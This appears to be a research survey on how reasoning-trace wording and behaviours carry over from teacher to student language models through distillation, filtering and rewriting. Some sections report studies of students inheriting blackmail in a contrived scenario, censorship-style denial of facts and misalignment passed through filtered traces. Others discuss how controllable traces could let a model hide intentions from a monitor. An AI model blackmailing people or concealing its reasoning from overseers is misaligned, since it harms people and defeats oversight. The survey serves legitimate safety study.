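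In early 2026 Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distilling its models through roughly 16 million requests from 24,000 accounts, according to *What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026), a survey sceptical of the accusation. The number of requests is about twenty times the number of examples in R1's fine-tuning set, but it does not show how many replies contained reasoning or how many became training data.

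Drift probably depends more on the form in which the rival receives the reasoning than on the amount. The software developer Ronacher (2026) explains that models with downloadable weights show their traces, while closed models usually hide them, though researchers have shown that the hiding is imperfect. An exact trace would include every odd usage, while a summary leaves out most of them, along with many of the intermediate steps, and takes on the style of the model that wrote it. A company that hides its traces to protect its skills may therefore also protect its competitors from its models' drift.

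### Traces on the open web

Model-written text can reach a new model even if the developer tries to avoid it. DeepSeek pretrained V3-Base on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic data, but it found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. These were probably ordinary chatbot answers, because V3-Base's data ends in July 2024 and OpenAI didn't release its first reasoning model, o1, until that September.

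To address possible contamination, DeepSeek repeated its reinforcement learning on a small Qwen mathematics model released in August 2024, too early to have been trained on o1 output. The model's AIME 2024 score rose to 22.3%, against 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can therefore develop without earlier reasoning models' traces. Web text collected now, however, may contain such traces, because people have been posting them online for about two years.

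Some developers try to keep model-written text out of their training data. Microsoft AI (2026) pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of human-generated text, without synthetic data, and tried to remove AI-written pages from what it had collected. It is hard to know how completely anyone can remove such pages at that scale.

There is less evidence about how much reasoning text has entered pretraining this way. In a 2025 study listed in Gwern.net's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, Pratyush Maini examined the rise of inner-monologue reasoning data in OpenAI's models between June 2023 and August 2025, and asked why models not designed to reason at length had begun "thinking out loud". The study covers those models' training data, not the amount of reasoning text on the web, so a company's deliberate use of traces could explain the rise just as well as accidental collection.

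### Where the successor starts

How much drift a successor can inherit depends on the parameters it starts from, as well as on the text.

If a developer continues training the old model, all of its habits are present at the start, including those that rarely appear in its successful traces, so s is initially 1. The drift would remain unless further training removed it.

DeepSeek's restart from V3-Base is less risky, because drift could pass only through the selected text. But reusing a base makes it harder to tell whether a model inherited drift from an earlier model's traces. If R1-Zero's language mixing came from V3-Base's training data, any other model built on V3-Base might mix languages too, even if it never saw R1-Zero's traces. Commenters on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* face the same problem in explaining why o3 and the GPT-5 models share odd words. The words could come from a common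 base or from training on o3's traces.

Starting from a freshly pretrained base model removes much of this ambiguity. The base shares no parameters with the old model, and if its pretraining text is mostly human, its wording starts out mostly human. If the new model picks up one of the old model's peculiar phrases after fine-tuning on the old traces, it most likely copied the phrase from those traces. But if the base's web data already contained the old traces, the model could have learned the phrase during pretraining.

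Training a new base takes enough time and money that developers have a reason to build several models on the same one. According to Ettinger and colleagues, pretraining, midtraining and long-context training took about 47 of the 56 days spent training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, including a day and a half for midtraining. They also cite a cost of $5.576 million for training DeepSeek-V3, while DeepSeek estimates that R1-Zero, R1 and their fine-tuning data cost $294,000 together. At those prices, a company could repeat the later stages many times before paying for a new base, each time training on the latest model's traces.

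| Route | What the successor receives | Who can inspect it | Is the base new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one release (*DeepSeek-R1*) | About 600,000 filtered traces, plus 200,000 other examples | DeepSeek; outsiders can sample the released models | No, V3-Base again |
| To smaller models (*DeepSeek-R1*) | The same 800,000 examples | As above | No, existing Qwen and Llama bases |
| Public datasets (*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*) | R1 traces with checked answers | Anyone | Usually not |
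| Midtraining and fine-tuning (Ettinger and colleagues) | Synthetic thinking traces | Anyone | Yes |
| One Claude model to the next (*The Unintelligibility Is Ours*) | Earlier models' traces, by a second-hand account | Anthropic | Not public |
| A rival's model (Frontier Model Forum) | Answers, summaries or traces, depending on access | The company that collected them | Varies |
| The open web (*DeepSeek-R1*) | Whatever model-written text people post | Anyone can read the pages, but few can see which ones a developer used | Yes |

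## Whether a student model takes over its teacher's wording

A student model could in principle learn how its teacher solves problems without learning how the teacher talks. Supervised fine-tuning makes no such distinction. Given a problem q and a teacher's text of T tokens, training lowers the cross-entropy loss

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σ_t log π_θ(o_t | q, o_{<t})

where π_θ(o_t | q, o_{<t}) is the probability that the student gives to the token the teacher actually wrote. Every token counts once, whether it is a step of algebra or a verbal tic. The examples in DeepSeek's set of 800,000 average 5,355 tokens, so if the final answer takes up 300 of them, about 94% of the terms in the loss come from the trace. The update has the same form as in reinforcement learning, except that the text comes from the teacher and the advantage is 1 for every token.

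Averaged over many traces, the loss is lowest when the student uses each word exactly as often as the teacher does in the same context. Suppose the teacher opens 25% of its solutions with "behold". The average loss on that first word depends on how often the student would write it:

- 1% of the time: −0.25 ln 0.01 − 0.75 ln 0.99 ≈ 1.16
- 25% of the time: −0.25 ln 0.25 − 0.75 ln 0.75 ≈ 0.56

Overuse also raises the loss, to about 0.81 for a student that writes "behold" 60% of the time. Training therefore pushes the student to use each odd word as often as the teacher does.

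The teacher's unusual words also get the largest corrections early in training. When the student assigns probability p to the teacher's next token, the upward push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. A word assigned a 1% probability gets a push of 0.99, compared with 0.10 for a word assigned 90%.

New senses of ordinary words can pass to a student in the same way. If a teacher regularly writes "watchers" where a person would write "readers", the student becomes more likely to write "watchers" in those places. The loss has no separate term for meaning, and the student can learn the usage without a definition.

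For a single word, the carry-over rate is easy to define:

s = (student's frequency − ordinary frequency) / (teacher's frequency − ordinary frequency)

If people open 1% of solutions with "behold", the teacher 25% and the student 19%, then s = (19 − 1)/(25 − 1) = 0.75. The loss pushes s toward 1, but training can end with s well below 1 because the developer may go through the data only two or three times, and a small student may not be able to reproduce everything in it. Rare habits may also be missing from the data. A habit that occurs in one trace out of 10,000 has about a 9% chance of appearing in a set of 920 traces, but it should appear about 80 times in a set of 800,000.

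### A student of 920 traces

The figure of 920 is from an experiment by Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), reported in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, that comes close to measuring carry-over directly. They had R1 solve each AIME problem from 1983 to 2023 once, then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on all the responses, including the roughly 15% with wrong answers. They compared the result with models that other groups had trained from the same base using outcome-based reinforcement learning and no example traces.

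They then counted words in the models' solutions to the AIME 2024 problems. "Wait", "maybe", "perhaps" and "alternatively" were common in the student's solutions and almost absent from those of the main reinforcement-learning model. The base model also rarely used them, while R1 used them about as often as the student did. Words like "denote" and "simplify" were about equally common in the student and the reinforcement-learning model, so the student had not simply become wordier overall.

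These models all share a base, so the base can't explain the student's habit. Reinforcement learning on that base didn't produce the habit either, which makes R1's traces by far the most likely source. These words seem to carry over at a high rate, even though the student's training set was nearly 900 times smaller than DeepSeek's.

However, these are ordinary words used in their ordinary senses, and "wait" usually marks a useful decision to check an earlier step. The student may have learned to check its work and picked up the word in the process. Hu and colleagues tested this by preventing the student from writing the most distinctive words. Its accuracy dropped somewhat but remained comparable, and it found other ways to express the same changes of direction. So the student learned the method and the wording together, but the method did not depend entirely on those words. The experiment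 doesn't show whether a student would pick up a useless word just as easily.

The student also scored 61.2% on AIME 2024, against 50.6% for the best of the reinforcement-learning models, and style may account for some of that lead. Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, discuss a 2025 result by Lippmann and Yang, who built a dataset of solutions with a uniform, systematic layout. Students improved more on this dataset than on the original solutions, which contained complex reasoning from a stronger model. Ngo and Chattopadhyay use the idea in reverse, to protect a teacher from being copied. When a user seems to be collecting training data, they alter the teacher's internal activations so that it writes in one of four styles:

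- a stream-of-consciousness scratchpad
- a digression into an irrelevant problem
- a false start that the teacher later corrects
- dense technical jargon

The style can change from one request to the next. The teacher's answers mostly stay correct, but students trained on them learn less, across several model families. Digressions and false starts change the content as well as the wording, so only the jargon style comes close to isolating the effect of wording.

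If a student's accuracy depends on the style of its examples, a developer who selects training data by student performance is also selecting a style, perhaps unintentionally. Lippmann and Yang's result suggests that this selection would favor consistent styles. A consistent style can still be unusual, so students might also perform well when trained on examples from a teacher that always used the same private shorthand.

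### Legibility scores for teachers and students

The words that Hu and colleagues counted are readable. The best-known study of unreadable text is Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which covers 14 models. The models answered hard science questions from GPQA Diamond without the usual multiple-choice options. GPT-4o then graded each trace for illegibility, giving higher scores to text that was harder to follow. R1 attempted 100 questions, three times each.

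R1, R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their traces, but their final answers were perfectly coherent. Claude models' traces were more legible. Traces became less legible as questions got harder, and larger models tended to write less legible traces than smaller models with the same kind of training. When Jose cut traces off at a legibility threshold, accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts contribute something. But cutting any trace short could lower accuracy, so testing this requires a comparison with equally long cuts to readable traces.

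In Jose's study, R1's traces had an average illegibility score of 4.30. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, which attributes much of R1's gibberish to the hosting service, reran Jose's code with a different host, and the average fell to 2.28. No trace scored above 5, whereas a fifth of those from the original host had scored 7 or more. R1's error rate also fell, from 40.3% to 28.8%, and on the questions where the original traces had averaged 7 or more, it fell from 78% to 48%. Removing an efficient private language should not have made the model more accurate, so the gibberish probably was not one.

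Jose found the rerun convincing and conceded that some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose also reported that the grader had inflated some scores for reasoning that was legible but difficult, and tentatively thought that the results for Qwen models depended less on the host. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models. Its author noticed that grading models often disagreed and suspected that some were reacting to Chinese characters that made sense in context.

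These problems make it hard to compare R1 with its distilled students. If the students scored one point lower, meaning that their traces were more legible, that would not show that the carry-over rate is well below 1. Changing the host moved R1's own score by two points, so a one-point gap could easily come from differences in how companies run the models. The students are also much smaller than R1, and Jose's results suggest that smaller models tend to be more legible anyway.

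DeepSeek's training sequence also complicates the comparison. R1 is not really the teacher of its distilled versions, because Dev2 generated most of the examples that trained all of them, including R1. A lower score for the small models could mean that R1 picked up new drift in its last stage of reinforcement learning, which the small models did not go through. We could learn little from that score about how much of Dev2's wording any of the models kept. A better test would compare the small models' traces with the 800,000 examples themselves, but only DeepSeek is known to have the full set.

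The same caution applies to *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025), which compared R1 with three of its distilled versions on 748 mathematics problems, from elementary to college level. One language model drew up a list of reasoning activities, such as breaking down the problem, calculating and concluding, and another assigned each step of a trace to one of them. The paper used these labels to calculate how likely each model was to go from one activity to another. The control was QwQ, which has the same architecture and size as one of the students but developed its reasoning through reinforcement learning.

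Matos and colleagues found that the students reproduced R1's style of reasoning under some conditions but diverged from it on simpler problems. A student's carry-over rate can therefore be high on one sort of problem and lower on another, and a single figure for s may not show this. The measure concerns the order of activities, so two models could match on it and still use quite different words. The comparison with QwQ is also complicated by a difference in temperature. Matos and colleagues ran the DeepSeek models at 0, where a model always writes its most likely next token, and QwQ at 0.6.

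### Traces that teach well and traces people can read

A developer might hope that the most readable traces also make the best teaching material. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, tested this on questions about overlapping periods of time, such as which other employer someone had while working at a particular university. They fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on four kinds of trace:

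- R1's own traces, where R1 had answered correctly
- summaries of those traces by GPT-4o-mini
- explanations of those traces, also by GPT-4o-mini
- short traces built by rule, which name the type of time relation and then quote the relevant fact

R1's traces produced the most accurate students, with the exception of one Qwen model. The rule-built traces produced the least accurate ones.

Bhambri and colleagues then recruited 100 people and split them into groups of 25. Each group saw only one kind of trace, and each participant rated five examples from 1 to 5.

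| Kind of trace | "I could follow each step" (higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| R1's own | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| Summaries | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| Explanations | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Built by rule | 4.84 | 2.31 |

The order of usefulness was thus nearly the reverse of the order of readability. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, describes a related finding from OpenAI. On coding and defensive security tasks, students trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, even after some further reinforcement learning.

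The results show that a developer who selects traces for the accuracy of the resulting student can't assume the traces will be readable. They don't show that strange wording helps a student learn. R1's traces are long and meandering, and people may have rated them poorly for that reason alone. Length could also explain why they teach well, since a longer trace contains more intermediate work and gives the student more room to compute. A fairer test of wording would hold the length and the steps constant.

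A second experiment in the same study is more relevant to inheritance. Bhambri and colleagues deliberately put the wrong type of time relation and an irrelevant fact into the rule-built traces, but left the final answers correct. A small Qwen student trained on the correct traces named the right type of relation 47% of the time, compared with 20% for one trained on the wrong traces. Yet the student trained on the wrong traces gave more correct final answers, 64% compared with 53%. A small Llama model showed the same pattern. In a larger Llama model, and on a second dataset of search-engine queries, the correct traces led to better answers.

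The students took over a feature that had no value and contradicted the answers they were learning to give. Checking only their final answers would not have revealed this. Bhambri and colleagues suspect that the students learned the structure of the traces but not their meaning, and that the cross-entropy loss encourages this.

These questions may be unusually favorable to that result, because the students hardly needed traces to answer them. The same Qwen model got 60% right after training on questions and answers alone, and the larger Llama model did best with that training. On a long mathematics problem, where later steps build on earlier ones, a student that copied nonsense into its working would probably do worse. Harmless oddities of wording, however, can accompany a correct argument at any level of difficulty.

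### How a borrowed style spreads

In all these experiments, the student learned from traces and then wrote traces for similar problems. In 2026, researchers found that a style can also carry over to tasks unrelated to the training data. They fine-tuned several models on another model's replies to everyday chat requests, then tested them on other tasks. The students mostly kept their scores on following instructions and on multiple-choice questions with one-token answers, but some did much worse on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, which need long working.

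Qwen models lost accuracy even when the replies came from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, so the loss can't be explained only by students imitating a weaker teacher. The researchers tentatively attribute it to reasoning style. Qwen models normally format their mathematics with LaTeX and markdown. After training on replies from a small Llama model, which rarely uses such formatting in chat, they stopped using it on mathematics problems. The students had done reinforcement learning in their own style and had no practice reasoning in the new one.

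Several checks support this account. Starting a student's solution with text the student had written before fine-tuning restored some of its accuracy. Training on lists of numbers from the same teacher did less damage than training on its chat replies, although the numbers were harder for the student to predict. The researchers also took a model whose reasoning can be switched on and off and trained it on replies without reasoning. It kept more of its ability when they switched reasoning back on.

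The students' mathematical writing changed although nobody had trained them on another model's mathematics. An odd style that a teacher developed on one kind of task could therefore appear in a student's traces on quite different tasks. Anyone tracing the origin of a strange phrase, such as the odd words that o3 and GPT-5 share, would have to look beyond the training examples that resemble the problem where it appeared.

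The borrowed style was also shallow, since a small amount of training on the student's own earlier chat replies usually restored most of its accuracy, again without any mathematics problems from the tests. Reinforcement learning was less reliable. These results suggest that a developer could undo an inherited style with little training, provided that the developer has text in the old style. Such text may be hard to find when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' traces. If the student's own earlier text already contains drift from previous generations, training on it would restore that drift too.

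In another test, the researchers trained a student on a mix of its own text and the teacher's, with a label in the prompt for each. The student reasoned as well as before when given the label for its own text, but lost accuracy when given the teacher's. It had learned both styles and used the one that matched the label. A model could likewise keep its ordinary English for conversation and use inherited shorthand only in its traces, so plain final answers are weak evidence that the traces are plain too.

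Two things limit how far these results extend to the loop. The students already had a settled reasoning style before the experiment, whereas DeepSeek's restart begins from a base model with no reasoning style to displace. Most of the tests also measured style only indirectly, through accuracy. A drop in accuracy shows that the students' reasoning changed, but not that it became less readable.

### Control over the trace

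Training on model-written text may also change how far a model can shape its reasoning trace when instructed to, an ability researchers call controllability. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measures it by combining ordinary test problems with instructions about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters, avoid certain words relevant to the problem, or add a given word to every sentence. The test has more than 13,000 such tasks, and the share of traces that complied ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. The traces often included remarks that the instruction was being broken, but the violations continued.

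A model with more control over its reasoning trace could hide its intentions from a monitor. Wang, Pachocki and colleagues use two rough indicators of how hard a model will be to monitor, which are this controllability and how well the model solves problems without a trace. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase controllability, while better pretraining and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a trace. They expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent.

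The finding on reinforcement learning seems to conflict with OpenAI's earlier results, in which controllability usually fell during training. It fell more than tenfold in one of the Olmo 3 models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics alone. Both results can be right if the effect depends on the tasks and on the text a model has seen before. For instance, a model that practices only mathematics gets no reward for following instructions about its wording, and may follow them less often as a result. If that is the explanation, the effect of one round of the loop on controllability would depend on the tasks and text the developer uses. Neither study measures the effect over several rounds.

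Controllability and legibility are different properties. A model that can write its whole trace in lowercase when asked is highly controllable by OpenAI's measure, and the lowercase trace is as easy to follow as a normal one. A model that fills its traces with "disclaim" and can't stop when told to has low controllability and poor legibility. So evidence that model-written data raises controllability is not evidence that it makes wording stranger.

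In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) measure legibility and also coverage, which is whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. High controllability threatens coverage more directly than it threatens legibility, because a model could leave out the incriminating step and write the rest in clear English. Drift mainly threatens legibility, since the step would still be in the trace but in words that a monitor might misread.

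## Whether filtering or rewriting the traces stops the inheritance

If students copy much of their teacher's wording, a developer could try to clean the traces before training on them. The usual filter, which keeps only traces that end in a correct answer, lets harmless odd wording through and can even make it more common.

Take again the model that writes "behold" in 40% of its careful solutions and 10% of its hasty ones, and uses each method half the time. Suppose careful solutions are right 80% of the time and hasty ones 40%. Careful solutions then make up two-thirds of the correct traces, so the share of correct traces containing "behold" is

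(2/3) × 40% + (1/3) × 10% = 30%

Before filtering, the share was 25%. The filter has added a little drift without any reinforcement learning.

### What a correct answer leaves open

Correct traces vary a lot in how easy they are to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, took about 84,000 traces from 12 open models and showed progressively longer opening portions of them to two small models, which then tried to finish the problem. A reasoning model T's main score is

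U(T) = (1/|X|) · Σ_x μ_T(x)

where μ_T(x) is the small models' accuracy after reading the first x% of T's correct traces, and X is the set of percentages tested.

GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, ranked near the bottom. The ranking only weakly supports Roytburg and colleagues' conclusion that the highest-performing models rank lowest. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first and third, and the overall correlation between accuracy and the score is −0.35. The score also tends to be higher for models that write longer traces, which may be why R1 scores well even though the human readers in Bhambri and colleagues' study found its traces the most demanding. A small model benefits from having every step written out.

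They also compared the legibility score with ratings from three reward models, which developers use to rate text. On 1,761 problems that all 12 models had solved, the ratings had almost no correlation with the score (between −0.09 and +0.02). A developer who kept only the highest-rated correct traces would therefore get traces about as legible, by this measure, as a random selection.

A model's reasoning can also get worse even when its answers are correct. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) checked a medical model's traces step by step before and after distillation. On the 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of mistaken steps rose from 22.1% to 37.5%, excluding steps marked as uncertain. If the distilled model's traces were then used to train another model, filtering for correct answers would leave those extra mistakes in the training data.

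When a model can't solve a problem, developers sometimes show it the answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this common shortcut in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write traces for 935 problems, both with and without seeing the answer. They kept only correct traces and fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.

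The copy trained on normal traces scored 95.1% on MATH-500 and 71.7% on AIME problems, while the other copy scored 78.9% and 44.4%. Length does not explain the lower scores, because a copy trained on normal traces cut to the length of the other traces still scored 95.0% on MATH-500.

When the model could see the answer, the answer appeared within the first fifth of the trace 47.4% of the time, compared with 26.6% for normal traces. Students trained on the two sets of traces carried this habit over to new problems, where they had no answer to look at, with rates of 48.7% and 36.5% respectively. The gap was 20.8 points in the training data and 12.2 points in the students, so about 0.6 of it carried over. This estimate is rough because the training and test problems were different, and because the student that stated answers early also wrote longer traces, so the same number of words took up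 a smaller fraction of them. Still, every trace containing the habit had passed the correctness filter, and a good part of the habit reached the student even though it did no good.

Lee and colleagues repaired much of the damage with a small edit. In the 438 traces that stated the answer early, they deleted the line where it first appeared, typically about 1.4% of the text. A student trained on the edited traces scored 88.8%, up from 64.2% for the unedited ones. Telling the model to derive the answer before stating it also helped, raising the score for the full set from 78.9% to 90.7%. Both repairs required knowing what was wrong with the traces, and a developer facing unfamiliar drift may not know that.

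*HEAL* (2026) offers a more automatic filter for traces written with the answer already known. For each step, it divides how surprising the text is by how uncertain the model still is about the answer after that step. A high ratio suggests a jump to the conclusion, and the filter discards the most suspect 20% of traces. Surprise could also help detect odd wording, but only if the scoring model doesn't tend to use the same wording, a condition that also applies to Meta's gibberish filter.

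### Deleting examples and replacing them

A more direct filter would delete every example that contains the unwanted feature. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind found in 2026 that this often works surprisingly poorly when the feature is a behavior.

The team took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and used them to train copies of Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining. One copy was trained on the original responses, written by QwQ and R1, and another on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students trained on Gemini's responses often doubted that the year was 2026, and they resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. Both behaviors were largely absent in students trained on the original responses, so the main cause was the responses rather than the prompts.

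To narrow down the source, the team picked out 734 prompts where either Gemini's response or the original mentioned a date, and 540 where either involved roleplay. Using Gemini's responses for only the date prompts was enough to make the student doubt the date. Using the original responses for those prompts and Gemini's for the rest removed the doubt. The roleplay prompts had the same effect on blackmail. But deleting these prompts and keeping Gemini's responses to the rest changed almost nothing.

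An independent researcher replicated the blackmail result with open models and 20,000 prompts. The teacher, a Gemma model, blackmailed nearly every time. The student was an Nvidia model that already had chat training, and training it on the teacher's responses raised its blackmail rate from about 5% to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 roleplay examples left the rate at 26.2%, while replacing the responses in those examples with ones from a Qwen model that rarely blackmailed reduced it to 8.7%. A smaller Qwen student that had only been pretrained hardly picked up the behavior.

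The replication also tested ways to keep a student from inheriting its teacher's habit of denying facts that the Chinese government censors. A classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 training examples as sensitive. A student trained without those 4 still denied about 35% of the documented facts it was asked about, compared with about 1% before training. Adding 660 questions about China to the training data, with honest answers from another model, lowered the rate to about 5%.

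This is probably because deletion leaves the student with no example of what to do in the situation, so it extrapolates from the rest of the teacher's responses. A replacement gives it a different behavior to learn. The DeepMind team isn't sure whether the student infers a whole character from the remaining examples or generalizes from mild instances of the behavior that the filter missed.

Later training may not remove the effects of fine-tuning. In a separate comparison, Google DeepMind found that each of two Gemini models behaved very similarly on safety tests after fine-tuning alone and in its production version. The team cautions that this may not hold for other model families. The finding is also about behavior, not wording, which reinforcement learning can change.

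### Signals with no visible meaning

Filtering sometimes fails because a model can pass on a trait through data that contains no visible sign of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They checked that the lists contained only numbers, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on them. That copy became much more likely to name owls as its favorite animal.

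Reasoning traces can carry such signals too. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write traces for mathematics problems and kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of misalignment. A student trained on those traces still became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not.

The effect largely disappears if the teacher and student come from different base models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why, and a simplified version fits in a few lines. Suppose teacher and student start from the same parameters, and further training has moved the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters. A student that reduces its squared error takes a step δ = η JᵀJΔ, so

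δ · Δ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The step never points away from the teacher's own change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee would not hold if the student had started from a different base, because its J would be a different matrix.

Subliminal learning probably doesn't explain the DeepMind result, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters. But it may matter for DeepSeek's recipe, where the model that wrote the 800,000 examples and the model that learned from them were both trained from V3-Base. In principle, the student could move toward the teacher's way of writing even when trained on traces with every odd phrase removed. However, the theorem gives the direction of the movement but not its size, and Cloud and colleagues tested preferences and misalignment, not wording.

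### What this means for wording

Deleting traces should work better against a single odd word than it did against blackmail. A student can pick up blackmail or a love of owls from training examples that contain neither, but an odd word has to appear in the examples. If a developer deletes every trace that contains "behold", no remaining example directly teaches the student to write it. A student whose base model uses the word in 1% of solutions would then probably not use it much more often after training.

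The doubts about the date are a reason not to rely on this, because a filter could detect the dates too. A teacher that writes "behold" may also write "lo" and "thus it follows". A student that learns this old-fashioned style from the remaining traces could start writing "behold" even if the word never appears in them. Nobody appears to have tested whether odd words return in this way.

Ordinary words used in new senses are harder to catch, and DeepSeek's readability filters would miss them. A search for o3's "watchers" would also return ordinary uses of the word, such as "bird watchers". Someone has to notice the new sense before searching for it, and a reviewing model trained on similar traces might accept it as normal.

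Deleting every mixed-language trace would also leave fewer hard problems in the training set, because language mixing is more common on harder tasks. Those are probably the problems a developer most wants to keep. Deletion would not remove a habit that the student model already has when training starts. Rewriting the traces in plain English keeps the problems and shows the student a different way to write, so it looks like the better option.

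### Rewriting with another model

Rewriting traces doesn't have to reduce accuracy much. In a 2025 experiment, researchers took 10,000 correct mathematics traces from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them. They then fine-tuned the base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on either the originals or the paraphrases. Accuracy on competition problems differed by only about 1.4 percentage points. Training on empty traces led to far lower accuracy. The model's performance evidently didn't depend much on the exact wording of its traces.

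In the published examples, the rewriting also had the side effect of replacing the teacher's mannerisms with the paraphraser's, which the student then picked up. The paraphraser tended to announce its steps with phrases such as "Doing subtraction", and it often turned a mild second thought into "This is wrong", which changed the meaning. On one problem, the student calculated a cosine correctly, then wrote "This is wrong" and gave a false reason.

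A rewrite can also leave much of the original wording in place. *Imprinting* (2026) trained some student models on responses from a harm-avoiding teacher and others on responses from a harm-accepting one, after other models had paraphrased the responses. The harm-avoiding teacher's students remained more harm-avoidant with every paraphraser. After paraphrasing by one of these models, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 63–66% of a selected set of teacher-specific words still distinguished the teachers. If odd words survived at that rate, rewriting would reduce a carry-over rate of 0.9 only to about 0.6. But the selected words were probably ordinary ones that a paraphraser had no reason to change. A paraphraser told to replace private abbreviations and unusual usages might remove more of the odd words.

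A rewritten trace can keep the original's answer and general meaning but teach a model less well. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes rewrites designed to pass quality checks while making the traces worse training material.

Other methods rewrite traces to suit the student. *TraceForge* (2026) trains a generator to produce traces in the style of the student's model family. In *Beyond the Answer* (2026), the student writes the first draft and the teacher corrects it, removing unsupported claims and spelling out missing links. Both methods should pass on less of the teacher's phrasing, although the teacher in *Beyond the Answer* may still reword some steps. They help limit drift only if the student's style is still close to ordinary language.

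Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed rewording the reasoning while the model works, instead of between generations. abramdemski discusses this scheme under the name "Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser". One model does the reasoning, another writes what the user sees, and a paraphraser rewords the reasoning before passing it along. Giving a word a private meaning would then be of little use, because the paraphraser might replace the word. Pointless words like "behold" could still spread, because they can be rewarded without carrying any meaning. A paraphraser that preserves meaning would also preserve any plan to deceive that the reasoning contains.

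None of these experiments rewrote traces with known drift into plain English and measured how much of the drift a student still shows. A commenter on *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* asked for similar experiments that train a model to "un-drift" its reasoning.

### Compressing the traces

Developers may also rewrite traces to shorten them, which saves money. Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026), in *Compress-Distill*, collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two large teachers. They used two ordinary instruction-following models to shorten the traces to 8.6–21% of their original length, then trained students of several sizes on the shortened versions.

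Training on shortened traces was two to nearly eight times faster, but overall accuracy fell for every student. With full fine-tuning on traces from the Qwen teacher, a 9-billion-parameter student scored 86.6% on the originals, 83.4% on traces shortened by a Llama model and 81.7% on the shorter ones from a Ministral model. For a 20-billion-parameter student, the figures were 81.5%, 76.9% and 75.4%. The losses were largest in medicine, where traces are dense with facts. In mathematics, one Llama student did better on shortened traces, because the long originals had trained it to produce rambling answers that hit the length limit.

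The students' traces were about as long as the rewritten ones. The Llama model's shortened versions of the Qwen traces averaged 1,008 characters, and the median student trace was between 1,004 and 1,085 characters, regardless of the student's size. This is good evidence that students learn a rewriter's style. Cutting off the original traces at the same length as the Ministral versions did not make students equally brief, so they had learned how the rewriter wrote as well as when to stop.

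Compression would remove many useless words, including a stray "behold", and both rewriters presumably wrote more ordinary prose than a heavily trained reasoning model does. But the connecting words that make a trace easy to read are also an obvious thing to cut, so a developer could get rid of odd vocabulary and end up with clipped shorthand. Griot and colleagues did not measure legibility, so it isn't clear which effect is larger.

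### Leaving the reasoning out

The surest way to avoid copying a teacher's traces is not to train on them. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) took this approach with agents, which carry out long tasks by running commands and calling other software. The student learned to reproduce the teacher's actions with its reasoning block left empty. In another version, it also learned to write a short summary of the teacher's reasoning outside the block. The researchers let the students reason freely during testing.

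They counted characteristic phrases in the reasoning of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen student and measured its success on AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks involving phone-style apps. The teacher was a larger Qwen model.

| What the student trained on | Opens with "The user" | Contains "Wait" | Contains "Let me" | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0% | 98% | 92% | 7.3% |
| Teacher's reasoning and actions | 85% | 5% | 1% | 29.2% |
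| Actions only | 0% | 90% | 96% | 17.9% |
| Actions and summaries | 0% | 77% | 85% | 34.5% |
| (The teacher itself) | 82% | 9% | 0% | 60.7% |

These figures allow an unusually direct estimate of the carry-over rate, with the student's earlier habits in place of ordinary language. For "Wait", training on the teacher's reasoning gives

s = (5 − 98) / (9 − 98) ≈ 1.04

so the student took over the teacher's habit completely. With actions only, s is about 0.09, and with summaries about 0.24. The phrases are harmless, and the counts come from one training run and the first two turns of each task. Even so, the contrast is large, and it comes from students that started out identical.

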